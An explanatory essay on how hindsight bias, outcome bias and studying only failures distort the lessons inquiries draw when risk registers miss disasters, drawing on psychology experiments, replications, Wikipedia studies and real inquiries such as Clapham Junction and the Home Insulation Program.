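# Hindsight bias and case selection in lessons from risk registers that missed disasters

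## What does it mean to say that a risk register missed a disaster?

A risk register is an organisation's list of the risks it recognises, usually with a likelihood, an impact, an owner and planned measures for each. Companies, hospitals, government departments and some national governments keep one. After a disaster, a judge, a commission, a regulator or the organisation itself often holds a formal inquiry. The investigators may find that the register left out the event or gave it a low score. They draw lessons from this, and other organisations revise their own registers.

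Lessons from risk registers that missed disasters are weaker than they look. People who know the outcome overestimate how foreseeable it was. Investigators also rarely open the registers of organisations where nothing went wrong, so they don't count the many risks that people left out without harm. Both problems start from an ambiguity in the word "missed", which can describe a blunder or a sensible decision followed by bad luck.

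### What goes on a register, and how it gets a score

*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a typical layout for a risk register. Each entry has a short description of the risk, estimates of its likelihood and impact, a planned response with a cost, and an owner responsible for it. Managers multiply likelihood by impact to get the exposure, which helps them rank the entries. They can then accept a harmful risk, transfer part of it (through insurance, for example), mitigate it or avoid it.

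Take an invented hospital beside a river. One entry in its register might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The river floods the basement and disables the backup generators |
| Likelihood | 2% a year |
| Impact | £5 million |
| Exposure | £100,000 a year |
| Response | Mitigate: move the generators upstairs, at a cost of £400,000 |
| Owner | Head of estates |

The hospital's board has also set a threshold of £10,000 a year, and nobody has to list a risk with a lower exposure. The flood's exposure is ten times the threshold. A light aircraft crashing into the generators would do more damage, perhaps £50 million, but the estates team puts the chance at one in a million a year. The exposure is therefore £50 a year, so the crash stays off the register.

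Many organisations score risks on scales instead of in money. One example is the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of its national security risk assessment. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), an accident or natural hazard scores 1 for likelihood if its chance over five years is below 0.2%, and 5 if the chance is above 25%. Impact runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). The hospital's flood, at 2% a year, has a chance of nearly 10% over five years, so it would score 4 for likelihood. Assessors score a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the event after they have set aside highly unlikely extremes. The scores therefore don't cover those extremes, even for risks on the register.

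At the hospital, the head of estates would draft the flood entry and the board would approve it, but a national register involves more people. According to an undated account published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), departments propose risks for the British assessment with a written rationale, and a cross-government steering group discusses them. The department that owns a risk then scores it, and panels of experts review the risks that cut across most areas. Lessons from earlier emergencies are grounds for a new entry, so what people conclude from one disaster can directly affect the next edition. For instance, the 2026 register has a new entry for "digital resilience failure", which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024.

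Scoring is less mechanical than the arithmetic makes it look. According to evidence before the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), the official formula gave pandemic influenza an impact of 4 out of 5 in 2009. The assessors concluded that the formula failed to capture the scale of a scenario with up to 750,000 deaths and, with experts, raised the score to 5.

### Why most events stay off

No register can list everything that might go wrong. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017), an earlier British edition, states explicitly that it does not list every harmful event. It included an accident or natural hazard only if it had at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years and met a minimum level of harm. The method document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry has roughly the same cut-off, 1 in 100,000 a year, and describes the assessment as "pragmatically selective".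 It accepts five reasons for leaving a risk out: the impact is too small to challenge central government, the chance is below the cut-off, a more likely risk would have much the same effects, the description is too specific to assess, or there is too little evidence. The 2026 edition of the register lists 95 risks.

Quinn and colleagues make a similar argument for ordinary organisations. They warn against leaving risks off the register arbitrarily, but accept that many risks carry so little exposure that they "need not be included", provided the whole organisation applies the same threshold.

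A longer register takes more time to review and leaves the board less time for each entry. Suppose each entry at the hospital takes its owner ten hours a year to review. Sixty entries take 600 hours, about a third of one person's working year, while 3,000 entries take 30,000 hours, about eighteen people's work for a year. If the board sets aside two hours for the register, it can spend two minutes on each of sixty entries, but under three seconds on each of 3,000, including both the flood and the aircraft entries.

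Listing a risk also costs money, because people tend to act on what is listed. Moving the generators would pay for itself in four years if it removed the whole flood risk. Spending £2 million to shield them from aircraft would take 40,000 years to pay for itself, and the hospital could instead use that money to reduce a risk more likely to harm its patients.

The form of the threshold matters as much as its level. An event with a 1 in 200,000 chance each year of killing 100,000 people would fall below the British likelihood cut-off, which applies however many people the event would kill. A rule that multiplies likelihood by impact might well include it, because its expected harm equals that of an accident that kills five people every ten years. Two careful organisations could therefore disagree about whether to list the event while each correctly followed its own rule.

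### Different ways to miss

When investigators report that a risk register missed a disaster, they may mean that nobody thought of the event, that someone thought of it but left it off, that it was listed and later removed, or that it stayed on the list with too low a score.

In Australia's Home Insulation Program of 2009, a stimulus scheme that paid rebates for home insulation, a risk was listed in the register and then removed. The Conversation's *Insulation royal commission exposes fatal market flaws* recounts the findings of a later royal commission. Officials had raised the danger of injury to installers at an early workshop, and early drafts of the register listed it. The entry disappeared between 10.54 and 12.05 on the morning of 27 March 2009, and nobody restored it over the next six months. In October an installer named Matthew Fuller died by electrocution, one of four men who died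 working under the programme. The consultant who ran the register told the commission that the work had focused on risks to the government, a reading of "risk" that the commissioner rejected. A separate legal risk plan did cover installers, but SBS's *Risk to insulation installers rated low* reports that its author rated their death or injury "less than unlikely".

Britain's risk assessments before Covid-19 included this type of event but underrated its possible size. They listed new infectious diseases with an overall rating of "High". But evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry shows that from 2009 to 2012 the assessors assumed such an outbreak would kill up to 100 people, and in 2013 and 2014 up to 200. They had in mind the 2002 outbreak of SARS, a respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus related to the one that causes Covid-19. Covid-19 killed vastly more people than they had assumed.

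With an underrated risk, as with an omitted one, the question is whether the judgement was reasonable when the authors made it.

### Four kinds of omission

Judging a decision ex ante means considering only what people could have known before the event, while judging it ex post means using knowledge of what happened. An omission is justified if it was reasonable ex ante, whatever happened later. Justified and unjustified omissions can each be followed by the event or not, which gives four possibilities. The table illustrates them with four invented riverside hospitals that each leave one risk off the register.

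| | The event does not happen | The event happens |
|---|---|---|
| Justified omission | Ashdown leaves off an aircraft crash, at one in a million a year. No aircraft comes down. | Birchwood makes the same estimate and the same decision. An aircraft destroys its generators. |
| Unjustified omission | Carlow leaves off flooding, although a map in its own estates office shows a 2% chance a year. The river stays low. | Denby has the same map and also leaves off flooding. The river rises and the power fails. |

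Birchwood and Denby look alike in hindsight because each had a disaster that was not on its register. If we group the cases by what was known and decided beforehand, Birchwood belongs with Ashdown, because the two made the same decision on the same information, and Denby belongs with Carlow.

Carlow's staff ignored their own map, and the hospital escaped a flood by luck. Such luck is common. If the chance of a flood is 2% a year, the chance of ten years without one is about 82%, so of a hundred hospitals that made Carlow's mistake on separate rivers, about 82 would reach the end of the decade unharmed. Ashdown and Carlow both have an uneventful omission, meaning a risk that was left off the register and then did not happen, and an outsider cannot tell which of the two was careless.

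Birchwood's misfortune is harder to accept, but a threshold makes cases like it inevitable. Suppose an organisation correctly leaves a thousand different events off its register, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a given year. On average, one of those events will strike that organisation every hundred years. Five hundred such organisations will together have about five unlisted disasters a year, even though none of them made a mistake in leaving those events off.

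Real cases fit the table less neatly. Decisions can be more or less reasonable, and people can dispute what evidence was "available". A map in the estates office clearly counts, but a study in a foreign journal may not. The threshold itself can be wrong. If Denby's board had set its threshold at £1 million a year, it could have left the flood off the register without breaking the rule, and the question would have been whether the rule was defensible.

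### Misjudging a case and misselecting the cases

Three problems can distort the lessons drawn from an inquiry's findings. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event as more likely, inevitable or foreseeable after learning that it happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as worse if it turned out badly than if it turned out well, even when it was based on the same information. A failures-only sample is a set of cases chosen because each ended in disaster. Social scientists call this way of choosing cases selection on the dependent variable.

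Hindsight bias and outcome bias both affect how people judge a single case, and psychologists have measured both in experiments. An investigator at Birchwood who decides after the crash that it had always been a fair possibility, perhaps one in a hundred, shows hindsight bias. A colleague shows outcome bias if they accept that one in a million was the right estimate but still think Birchwood's managers were worse at their jobs than Ashdown's, even though both groups did the same thing.

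A failures-only sample is misleading even when the judgement of each case is correct. Suppose a fair investigator visits only Birchwood and Denby, the two hospitals that had a disaster. She correctly clears Birchwood and faults Denby. She also notices that both registers have only sixty entries, and she recommends longer ones. But the registers at Ashdown and Carlow, which she never visited, also have sixty entries. She could not have learned from her sample that short registers are equally common among hospitals that had no disaster.

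Hindsight bias and case selection therefore need different remedies. Hiding the outcome from the investigator might correct her view of Birchwood, but it would not add any hospitals to her list. Sending her to all four would fix the list, but if she knew the outcomes she might still condemn Birchwood and approve of Carlow.

Auditors of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no large disasters in their own field to study, so they borrow lessons from other industries. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that many industries brought in rigorous outside scrutiny only after serious incidents, such as the 1937 sulfanilamide poisonings that killed over 100 people in the United States, and they hope AI can improve without a catastrophe to force it. They draw on aviation's strong safety record, but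 also on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the collapses of Enron and Wirecard, and the 2008 Chinese milk scandal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' published safety policies against standards adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Borrowing lessons is sensible when the alternative is to wait for an AI disaster, but auditors who learn from famous crashes and collapses start with a sample of only failures, because those cases became famous by ending badly.

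## How does knowing the outcome change judgements of what was foreseeable?

Hindsight bias is hard to isolate in inquiries because every investigator knows the outcome from the start. Psychologists can isolate it in experiments by giving several groups the same evidence and telling only some of them the outcome.

### The British and the Gurkhas

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, described three experiments that started this line of research. In Experiment 1, students in Israel read about 150 words on the war that began in 1814 between British forces in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage included evidence favouring each side. For example, the Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000, but they fought bravely on ground that suited their raids, and the older British commanders were used to war on the plains.

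One group read only the passage. Four more groups each read it with an extra sentence reporting a different outcome: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate without a peace settlement or a stalemate with one. The British won the real war, so three of these four groups read a false ending. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, based on the passage.

Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. False endings had the same effect. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those who read no ending. Fischhoff repeated the procedure with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read an ending gave it a higher probability than students who hadn't, by 10.8 percentage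 points on average. Only about 2% of the students who had read an ending called it 100% likely.

Trying to ignore a known outcome may not protect an investigator from hindsight bias, even if she is aware of the problem. In Experiment 2, Fischhoff asked eighty students to read the four stories, each with an ending, and answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened. The average effect was 9.2 points, barely smaller than in the earlier experiment, and chance could explain the difference.

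Investigators also have to judge what other people could have foreseen, and Experiment 3 was closer to that task. Another 94 students guessed how students who didn't know the endings had answered. Those who knew an ending themselves guessed probabilities for it that were 8.7 points higher, on average, than the guesses of those who didn't.

The war is the best-known of the four stories, but it is a poor example of people failing to ignore an ending. The table shows the average probability students assigned to each ending of the war.

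| Ending | Experiment 1: read no ending | Experiment 1: read this ending | Experiment 2: comparison group with no ending | Experiment 2: read this ending and tried to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% | 29.4% | 29.8% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 23.5% | 21.7% |
| Stalemate, no settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| Stalemate with settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 12.4% | 21.2% |

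When students tried to ignore the ending of the war, two of their four estimates were higher than the comparison group's and two were lower, for an average rise of about one point. The overall result of Experiment 2 therefore comes mainly from the other three stories. Fischhoff attributed the weak figures for the war to sampling error. That is plausible with 15 to 20 students in a group, but the strong figures for the other stories came from groups just as small.

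### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Psychologists now divide hindsight bias into three components. *I knew it all along* (von der Beck, 2018) illustrates them with a car accident on an icy road. Someone who hears about the accident may recall having thought it more likely than they did (memory distortion). They may feel that the crash was bound to happen with the road in that state (an impression of inevitability). Or they may feel that they could have predicted it themselves (an impression of foreseeability).

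Researchers measure memory distortion by recording people's predictions before an event and asking for them again afterwards. Fischhoff and his colleague Ruth Beyth did this in early 1972, when President Nixon was about to visit China and the Soviet Union. People estimated the chances of various events on the trips, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that hadn't.

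Errors like these may be a side effect of useful learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which people's memories of their own estimates shifted even when they had learned facts only about other objects of the same kind. Their estimates for new objects also improved.

The components can occur separately. A voter can remember their election forecast correctly and still be convinced that the result was inevitable, and an event can look inevitable without looking foreseeable. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, treat the components as levels, with memory at the bottom and foreseeability at the top, although they found the evidence for this arrangement sparse.

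In an inquiry, different people are prone to different components of hindsight bias. Suppose the head of estates at Denby, the hospital that ignored its own flood map, gives evidence about how likely she had thought a flood was. She may remember thinking it more likely than she did at the time. The investigator never made an estimate to misremember, but he can still come to feel that the basement was bound to flood and that competent staff would have known it. Roese and Vohs give an example from a malpractice case, in which a doctor who has seen an unmistakable tumour on a recent X-ray testifies that a colleague should have spotted it on an earlier one, which looks fine to the unaided eye.

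### How the ending steers the search for causes

Impressions of inevitability seem to come mainly from the way people explain events. According to causal model theory, which Nestler, Blank and von Collani set out in 2008 and von der Beck summarises, people who learn of an event want to understand why it happened, so they look for earlier conditions that could have led to it. Conditions that fit the outcome come to mind more easily and receive more weight, while those that pointed elsewhere receive little weight or never come to mind. People then join the remaining conditions into a causal story in which the event looks likely. They don't notice that they have been selective, so they take the story for a fair picture of the situation beforehand.

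At Denby, an investigator who knows about the flood would ask for the flood map, the basement plans and the rainfall figures. He would have less reason to ask how many winters had passed without a flood, or what else worried the estates team that year. If the generators had failed in a fire instead, he would have chosen different papers from the same files and might have found the fire just as predictable.

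Knowing the outcome similarly affected which facts Fischhoff's students considered relevant. They rated the relevance of each piece of evidence on a seven-point scale. One piece was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Among Hebrew-speaking students, those who believed that the British had won gave it an average of 5.8, compared with 4.1 among those who believed that the Gurkhas had won and 4.3 among those given no ending. Fischhoff also considered a simpler explanation, that people start from 100% for the event that happened and don't adjust far enough downwards. That could account for the higher probabilities, but it would not explain why the students' views of which facts mattered depended on the outcome.

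The theory also implies that the bias should be weak when people can't find a good explanation for the outcome. Von der Beck cites studies in which people who failed to make sense of an outcome showed no hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs say that a surprising outcome can produce a stronger bias than usual if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise. This is a problem for inquiries, whose job is to produce a coherent explanation of a surprising event.

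In two studies, von der Beck found that a plausible guess about what had happened could distort people's judgements about as much as definite knowledge did. An investigator who settles on a theory in the first week may therefore start to find the supposed cause obvious before all the evidence has been collected.

The warnings that an inquiry finds can still be real. Denby's map did show the danger, but hindsight makes it hard to see how the map looked among all the other documents in the office. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the American surprise at Pearl Harbor and described a signal before the event as "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings".

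### How large is the effect?

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have given conflicting results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated Experiment 2 with 890 people and found a mean effect of d = 0.60. Here d is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.60 means that about 66% of the time, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will rate it as more likely than a randomly chosen person who doesn't, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

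Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew an ending and those who didn't. In an exploratory analysis that pooled all their comparisons, they report an effect size of d = 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37. The interval is oddly lopsided around 0.12, so one of these numbers may be a misprint. That makes the interval weak evidence that the effect was above zero.

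FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists both of these attempts and another failed attempt by Pinto in 2024. Pinto and Seda describe their null results in almost the same words, and both also studied depressive symptoms. They may have been reporting on a single project, so the record may not amount to two independent failures against one success.

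The Brazilian result isn't obviously due to too few participants. If Seda and colleagues divided their participants evenly among five groups, each group had about 86 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.60 more than 90% of the time. The translation, the participants or the way they took the test might explain the result, but the published figures don't show which.

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give averages between these extremes. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the judgement, equivalent to a d of about 0.35, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, coded 252 effects from 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39 (confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). At that size,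 a person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than a person who doesn't about 61% of the time.

Even these averages may be too high for disasters. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events or case histories, and larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. Also, 83 of the 95 studies they analysed were published, and journals tend to prefer positive results.

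Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that the bias appears in a wide variety of experiments and real settings. It also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them to reconstruct earlier points of view might reduce it. Fischhoff chose studies that he particularly likes, so the review is better evidence of how widely the bias occurs than of its average size. The evidence as a whole supports a real effect that is small to moderate on average (d of roughly 0.35 to 0.4) and varies a good deal between tasks.

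An effect of this size matters most when the decision is close. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that the bias would change the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what they learned about the outcome. Under some conditions it would change nobody's decision. In Fischhoff's first experiment, learning that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. At the riverside hospital, where the threshold was £10,000 a year, doubling the odds would move a risk with an exposure of £6,000 above the threshold. It would make no difference to the aircraft crash, because an investigator would have to overrate its £50 exposure 200-fold for it to reach the threshold.

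It is an open question whether people overrate very rare events by that much. In Fischhoff's first experiment, students who didn't know the ending gave the outcomes average probabilities between 6% and 44%, far higher than the probabilities of most risks that organisations leave off a register. He found that the less likely an outcome had seemed, the more its estimated odds rose once people heard that it had happened, but it would be rash to extend that trend from 6% to one in a million.

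### When the odds are known and only the result differs

Baron and Hershey ran the classic experiments on outcome bias in 1988, and *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) describes their method. In Experiment 1, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions, some of which differed only in whether the treatment had worked. They gave higher ratings when it had. The effect was 0.53 when a physician made the decision and 0.21 when the patient did, though the sample was so small that the true effect for patients could easily be zero. Across all the scenarios, the effect was 0.90.

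Participants in that experiment saw both versions of a case, and some remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Aiyer and colleagues therefore showed each of their 692 participants only one version. In their case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. The versions differed in whether the man or his physician chose to go ahead, and in whether the operation succeeded or failed. Participants had to answer questions about these facts correctly, including the 8% death rate, before they could rate the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

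Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed (d = 1.10). The patient's decision averaged 1.76 after a success and 0.90 after a failure (d = 0.77). Since all the participants knew the death rate, a distorted estimate of the general risk can't explain the gap. The experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that some of them suspected the physician had overlooked something about this particular man. The average rating stayed above zero even after a failure, so participants on the whole still approved of the decision, but less strongly.

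These effects are about two to three times the average for hindsight bias, but they come from a single scenario in which only the outcome varied, so they don't show that outcome bias is generally stronger. Because no group rated the decision without learning the result, it is also unclear how much of the gap came from praise for success and how much from blame for failure.

Most participants did not regard taking the outcome into account as a mistake. When Aiyer and colleagues asked whether one should do so, the average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Only 44 people leaned towards no, and they too gave higher ratings after a success (d = 0.64). An organisation that wants its investigators to judge decisions on the information available at the time will therefore have to persuade many of them that this is the right standard, and those who already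 agree may still fail to apply it.

### The city that decided against a flood precaution

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) report the closest laboratory match to judging an omitted risk. They played a 30-minute tape with slides to 76 Stanford undergraduates. In the story, the city of Duluth had built a drawbridge and employed an operator to raise it while the river was busy with boats. The city had to decide whether to also pay for an operator in winter, in case ice or debris jammed under the bridge and flooded the banks.

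A winter operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cause $1 million of damage, so hiring the operator was worthwhile only if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year. Risk registers multiply likelihood by impact in the same way, and American courts often use this calculation to define negligence. The river had risen to dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years but had never reached the height of the new bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in winter in ten years, while a retired colleague recalled four or five cases in forty years.

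Kamin and Rachlinski presented this evidence to 25 students as a planning hearing, before any flood. Six, or 24%, wanted to hire the operator. Another 26 students heard the same evidence presented as a trial. In this version, the city had decided against an operator, a barge had jammed under the bridge in the first winter, and the flood had damaged a bakery, whose owner was suing. The judge told these students to consider only what the city could have known when it made the decision. Fifteen, or 58%, held the city liable.

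A third group of 25 heard the trial, but the judge also warned them about hindsight and asked them to think of all the ways events might have turned out differently. Fourteen of them (56%) still found against the city. Across both trial groups, 57% found against the city for a decision that three quarters of the students at the hearing would have made.

The gap of 33 percentage points is larger than Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's highest estimate of the share of changed decisions. With so few students, the counts are compatible with a true gap anywhere from about 11 to 54 points. Part of the gap may come from the setting, because a trial, unlike a planning hearing, invites people to assign blame. The students also decided alone after half an hour, while an inquiry panel can spend months studying and debating the documents.

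Outcome bias may also have played a part. Students at the trial gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood, which fits hindsight bias. But their answers clustered around the 10% cut-off, and those who held the city liable put the chance at about 18% on average. Some may have decided first that the bakery deserved compensation and then picked a number to match. Kamin and Rachlinski accept that they can't rule this out with their data.

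They also suggest that the students at the hearing may have been the ones who were wrong, because people may underestimate dangers they have not yet seen. There is some support for this in the Nixon study, where too many of the events that people had called extremely unlikely happened. If the true chance of a flood was 15%, the trial students who found against Duluth had the better estimate, even if they reached it only because they knew about the barge.

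## Do inquiry reports carry hindsight bias, and can it be reduced?

Unlike the people in most of these experiments, the members of an inquiry work together and have to support their findings with documents. These practices might remove the bias, or they might only make a biased account better documented. The closest measured evidence comes from Wikipedia, whose volunteers also write together and have to cite sources.

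### What a disaster does to an encyclopedia article

Wikipedia keeps past versions of its articles, so researchers can compare an article about a power station from before an accident with a later version. Von der Beck and her colleagues did this for many kinds of event and looked at how strongly each version suggested that the event was likely, inevitable or foreseeable. Most articles showed no hindsight bias. The exceptions were articles about disasters, whose later versions made the event look more predictable than the earlier ones had.

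Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2020), in *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias*, found Wikipedia less prone to the bias than individual people. Writing together from cited sources may therefore protect ordinary articles, but this gives little reassurance about inquiries, because they usually investigate disasters. Von der Beck attributes hindsight bias about disasters to a special need to understand why they happened so that people can prevent the next one, and inquiries exist largely to meet that need.

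The English Wikipedia article on the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, which an earthquake and tsunami wrecked in March 2011, shows how hindsight bias can enter an account of a disaster. Eight weeks after the disaster, the article strongly suggested that an accident had been coming, while the version from just before it did not. The difference came mainly from newly added facts that people had already known before the disaster, such as the risks of that type of reactor. Adding such facts doesn't break Wikipedia's rules on neutral writing and checkable sources. The distortion comes from which true facts the editors look for. An inquiry into the flood at Denby, the invented hospital that ignored its own flood map, could likewise get every fact right and still make the flood look more predictable than it was.

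Old and new versions of an article can differ for many reasons, so von der Beck also ran an experiment. She gave 176 people the same eleven short newspaper articles about a fictitious dam in Spain and asked them to write a Wikipedia-style article about it. Only some of them were told that the dam had collapsed. Three raters, who didn't know which writers had been told, scored how strongly each article suggested a disaster, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). Articles by writers who knew about the collapse averaged 2.49 and the others averaged 1.92, both below the scale's midpoint of 3. The gap is about three quarters of a standard deviation, which means that a random article from the first group would suggest a disaster more strongly than a random article from the second about 70% of the time.

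Some participants wrote alone and others wrote together through an online tool, with no detectable difference in bias between them. Von der Beck also cites earlier studies that found at least as much hindsight bias in small groups as in individuals. Adding members to an inquiry panel is therefore unlikely to help much if they all know the outcome and lean the same way.

A biased article can affect its readers too. In two experiments published as *Cultural Interpretations of Global Information?* (2017), participants read either the earlier or the later version of the Fukushima article. The first experiment had 446 participants from six countries, all of whom already knew about the disaster. Those who read the later version rated the disaster 1.21 points more likely on an 11-point scale and 0.27 points more foreseeable on a 5-point scale, but no more inevitable. The second experiment had 144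 participants from the United States and Vietnam. Americans who read the later version rated the disaster more likely than those who read the earlier one (7.80 against 6.69), but the Vietnamese ratings barely differed (5.19 against 4.88). Von der Beck suggests that the Vietnamese participants may have settled on an explanation long before, or that the translated article suited Western readers better, but she didn't test either idea.

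The pattern was different for an accident that readers had never heard of, at the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric station in Russia. People who read the biased article judged the accident more inevitable than did people who had read only a short account of it (d = 0.62). The differences in likelihood and foreseeability were small enough to be due to chance. Biased texts seem to influence readers, but the effect varies from case to case.

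Some of this influence may be justified. A reader who learns that a type of reactor had known weaknesses has good reason to think an accident more likely, and the experiments can't separate such learning from bias. Readers of an inquiry report have the same difficulty, because they can check the warnings that the investigators chose to print but rarely see the reassuring documents that were left out.

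### Do the results carry over to inquiries?

No study appears to have measured hindsight bias in inquiry reports themselves. Goodwin, Clarry and colleagues (2025), in *What we do and do not know about public inquiries*, reviewed 57 works and found that researchers had concentrated on politics, procedure, how inquiries interpret events, whether anyone learns from them and how they have changed. They cite an observation by the researcher Kieran Walshe that inquiry panels rarely reflect on their own beliefs or biases. Research on hindsight bias in texts has meanwhile stayed close to Wikipedia, as in the field study and three experiments that Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst (2023) describe in *What Determines Hindsight Bias in Written Work?*

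The gap exists because measuring the bias in the Fukushima article required a version from before the accident, and nobody writes an inquiry report before the disaster. As a substitute, researchers could compare inspection reports from before a disaster with the inquiry's later description of the same site. They would remove every mention of the outcome from both and ask raters how dangerous each one makes the site sound.

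Inquiries have some protections against hindsight bias that Wikipedia lacks. *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989) describes the inquiry into a London rail crash that killed 35 people in December 1988. The inquiry heard 122 witnesses over 56 days and considered more than 13,000 pages of documents. It also wrote to people it might criticise, setting out the possible criticisms so that they could find a lawyer and respond. People in that position have good reason to remind the inquiry what else they were dealing with at the time, whereas nobody does this for the engineers in the fictitious dam case.

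The chair of an inquiry, however, has more control over the story than any single Wikipedia editor. Goodwin and colleagues describe research showing that even a plain chronology suggests a plot through the choice of where it starts, where it stops and which events it includes. The same research found that reports can imply blame by setting people's actions beside what a professional might be expected to know. Alaszewski (2024), in *Hindsight*, notes that after a collective disaster there is pressure to identify why risks were not foreseen. An investigator who accepts that question as posed assumes that someone could have foreseen them.

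Many inquiry reports therefore seem likely to show hindsight bias, as the Wikipedia articles on disasters do. The size of that bias is unknown, and the 0.57-point gap in the dam experiment can't be converted into a figure for a real inquiry.

### Do trained investigators do better?

In *Investigators are human too* (2025), Lea, Budworth and colleagues tested 212 people, including 41 experts in patient safety or incident investigation. Each participant read about three hospital incidents, with the findings of an investigation. The researchers varied only whether the patient came to little or no harm, suffered severe harm or died. Participants then rated how responsible the staff were and chose up to five of eight recommendations, two of which were punitive.

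The average rating of staff responsibility, on a five-point scale, rose from 2.99 when the patient came to little or no harm to 3.25 when the patient died. This is outcome bias, since the staff did the same things in each version. The table shows the share of each group that chose at least one punitive recommendation.

| Group | Little or no harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public (100 people) | 25% | 27% | 34% |
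| Healthcare staff (71 people) | 13% | 13% | 25% |
| Experts (41 people) | 15% | 12% | 24% |

Lea and colleagues conclude that expertise reduces the bias without removing it. The experts were more lenient and held staff less responsible overall than the other groups did, but that doesn't show that the outcome influenced them less. The share of experts who chose punishment rose by about ten percentage points between the mildest outcome and the worst, much like the public's. That rise amounts to only four people, which is too few to tell whether the outcome influenced experts less, more or equally.

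The study provides less evidence about hindsight bias. Participants rated the incidents as highly avoidable (about 4 out of 5) whatever happened to the patient. Hindsight bias might explain this, because everyone knew that something had gone wrong, but no group judged the same hospital before an incident for comparison. Lea and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine hindsight bias specifically.

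*A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) used material closer to that of a real inquiry, a case based on a published investigation into a homicide. Groups of doctors in England and Wales discussed the case, and halfway through the researchers revealed one of three endings: a suicide, a homicide or no incident. The doctors kept to the treatment plans they had favoured, but they read the case differently. Those who heard about a homicide tended to pick out passages about risk to others that they had previously given less attention. Those who heard that nothing had happened thought much better of the original plan. These preliminary results come from ten participants, too few to show much about how common the reaction is. They fit causal model theory, in which people who know an outcome look for the conditions that lead to it.

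### How investigators try to be fair

Some investigators try to guard against hindsight bias. The Clapham Junction crash happened because a signal failed to turn red. During rewiring work, someone had left an old wire connected at one end and loose at the other, where it touched a terminal and let current bypass the circuit that detected trains. Once an investigator knows this, every earlier shortcoming in training or testing seems to lead to that wire. Hidden, who led the inquiry, wrote that he had tried throughout to remember the dangers of "the powerful beam of hindsight", which can distort. He concluded that he had to avoid it to be fair and accurate.

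His statement is evidence of good intentions, but Fischhoff's students also tried to ignore what they knew, and on average they failed. Hidden's aims also conflicted. He wanted to reduce the risk of another such accident "as near to zero as was humanly possible". That goal is understandable for a railway's future, but it would be an unfair standard for judging its past managers, because almost any precaution they had not taken would count against them.

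The explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire on 11 December 2005 led to a sharper dispute. About 250,000 litres of petrol overflowed from a storage tank and ignited after the tank's gauge stuck and a separate switch failed to cut off the supply. The site belonged to a joint venture between the oil companies Total and Chevron. Total was responsible for safety there and later pleaded guilty to safety offences. Booth, an emeritus professor at Aston University, argues that the prosecution's evidence was full of hindsight bias. He discloses that Total hired him as an expert in the case and tells readers to treat this as another source of bias.

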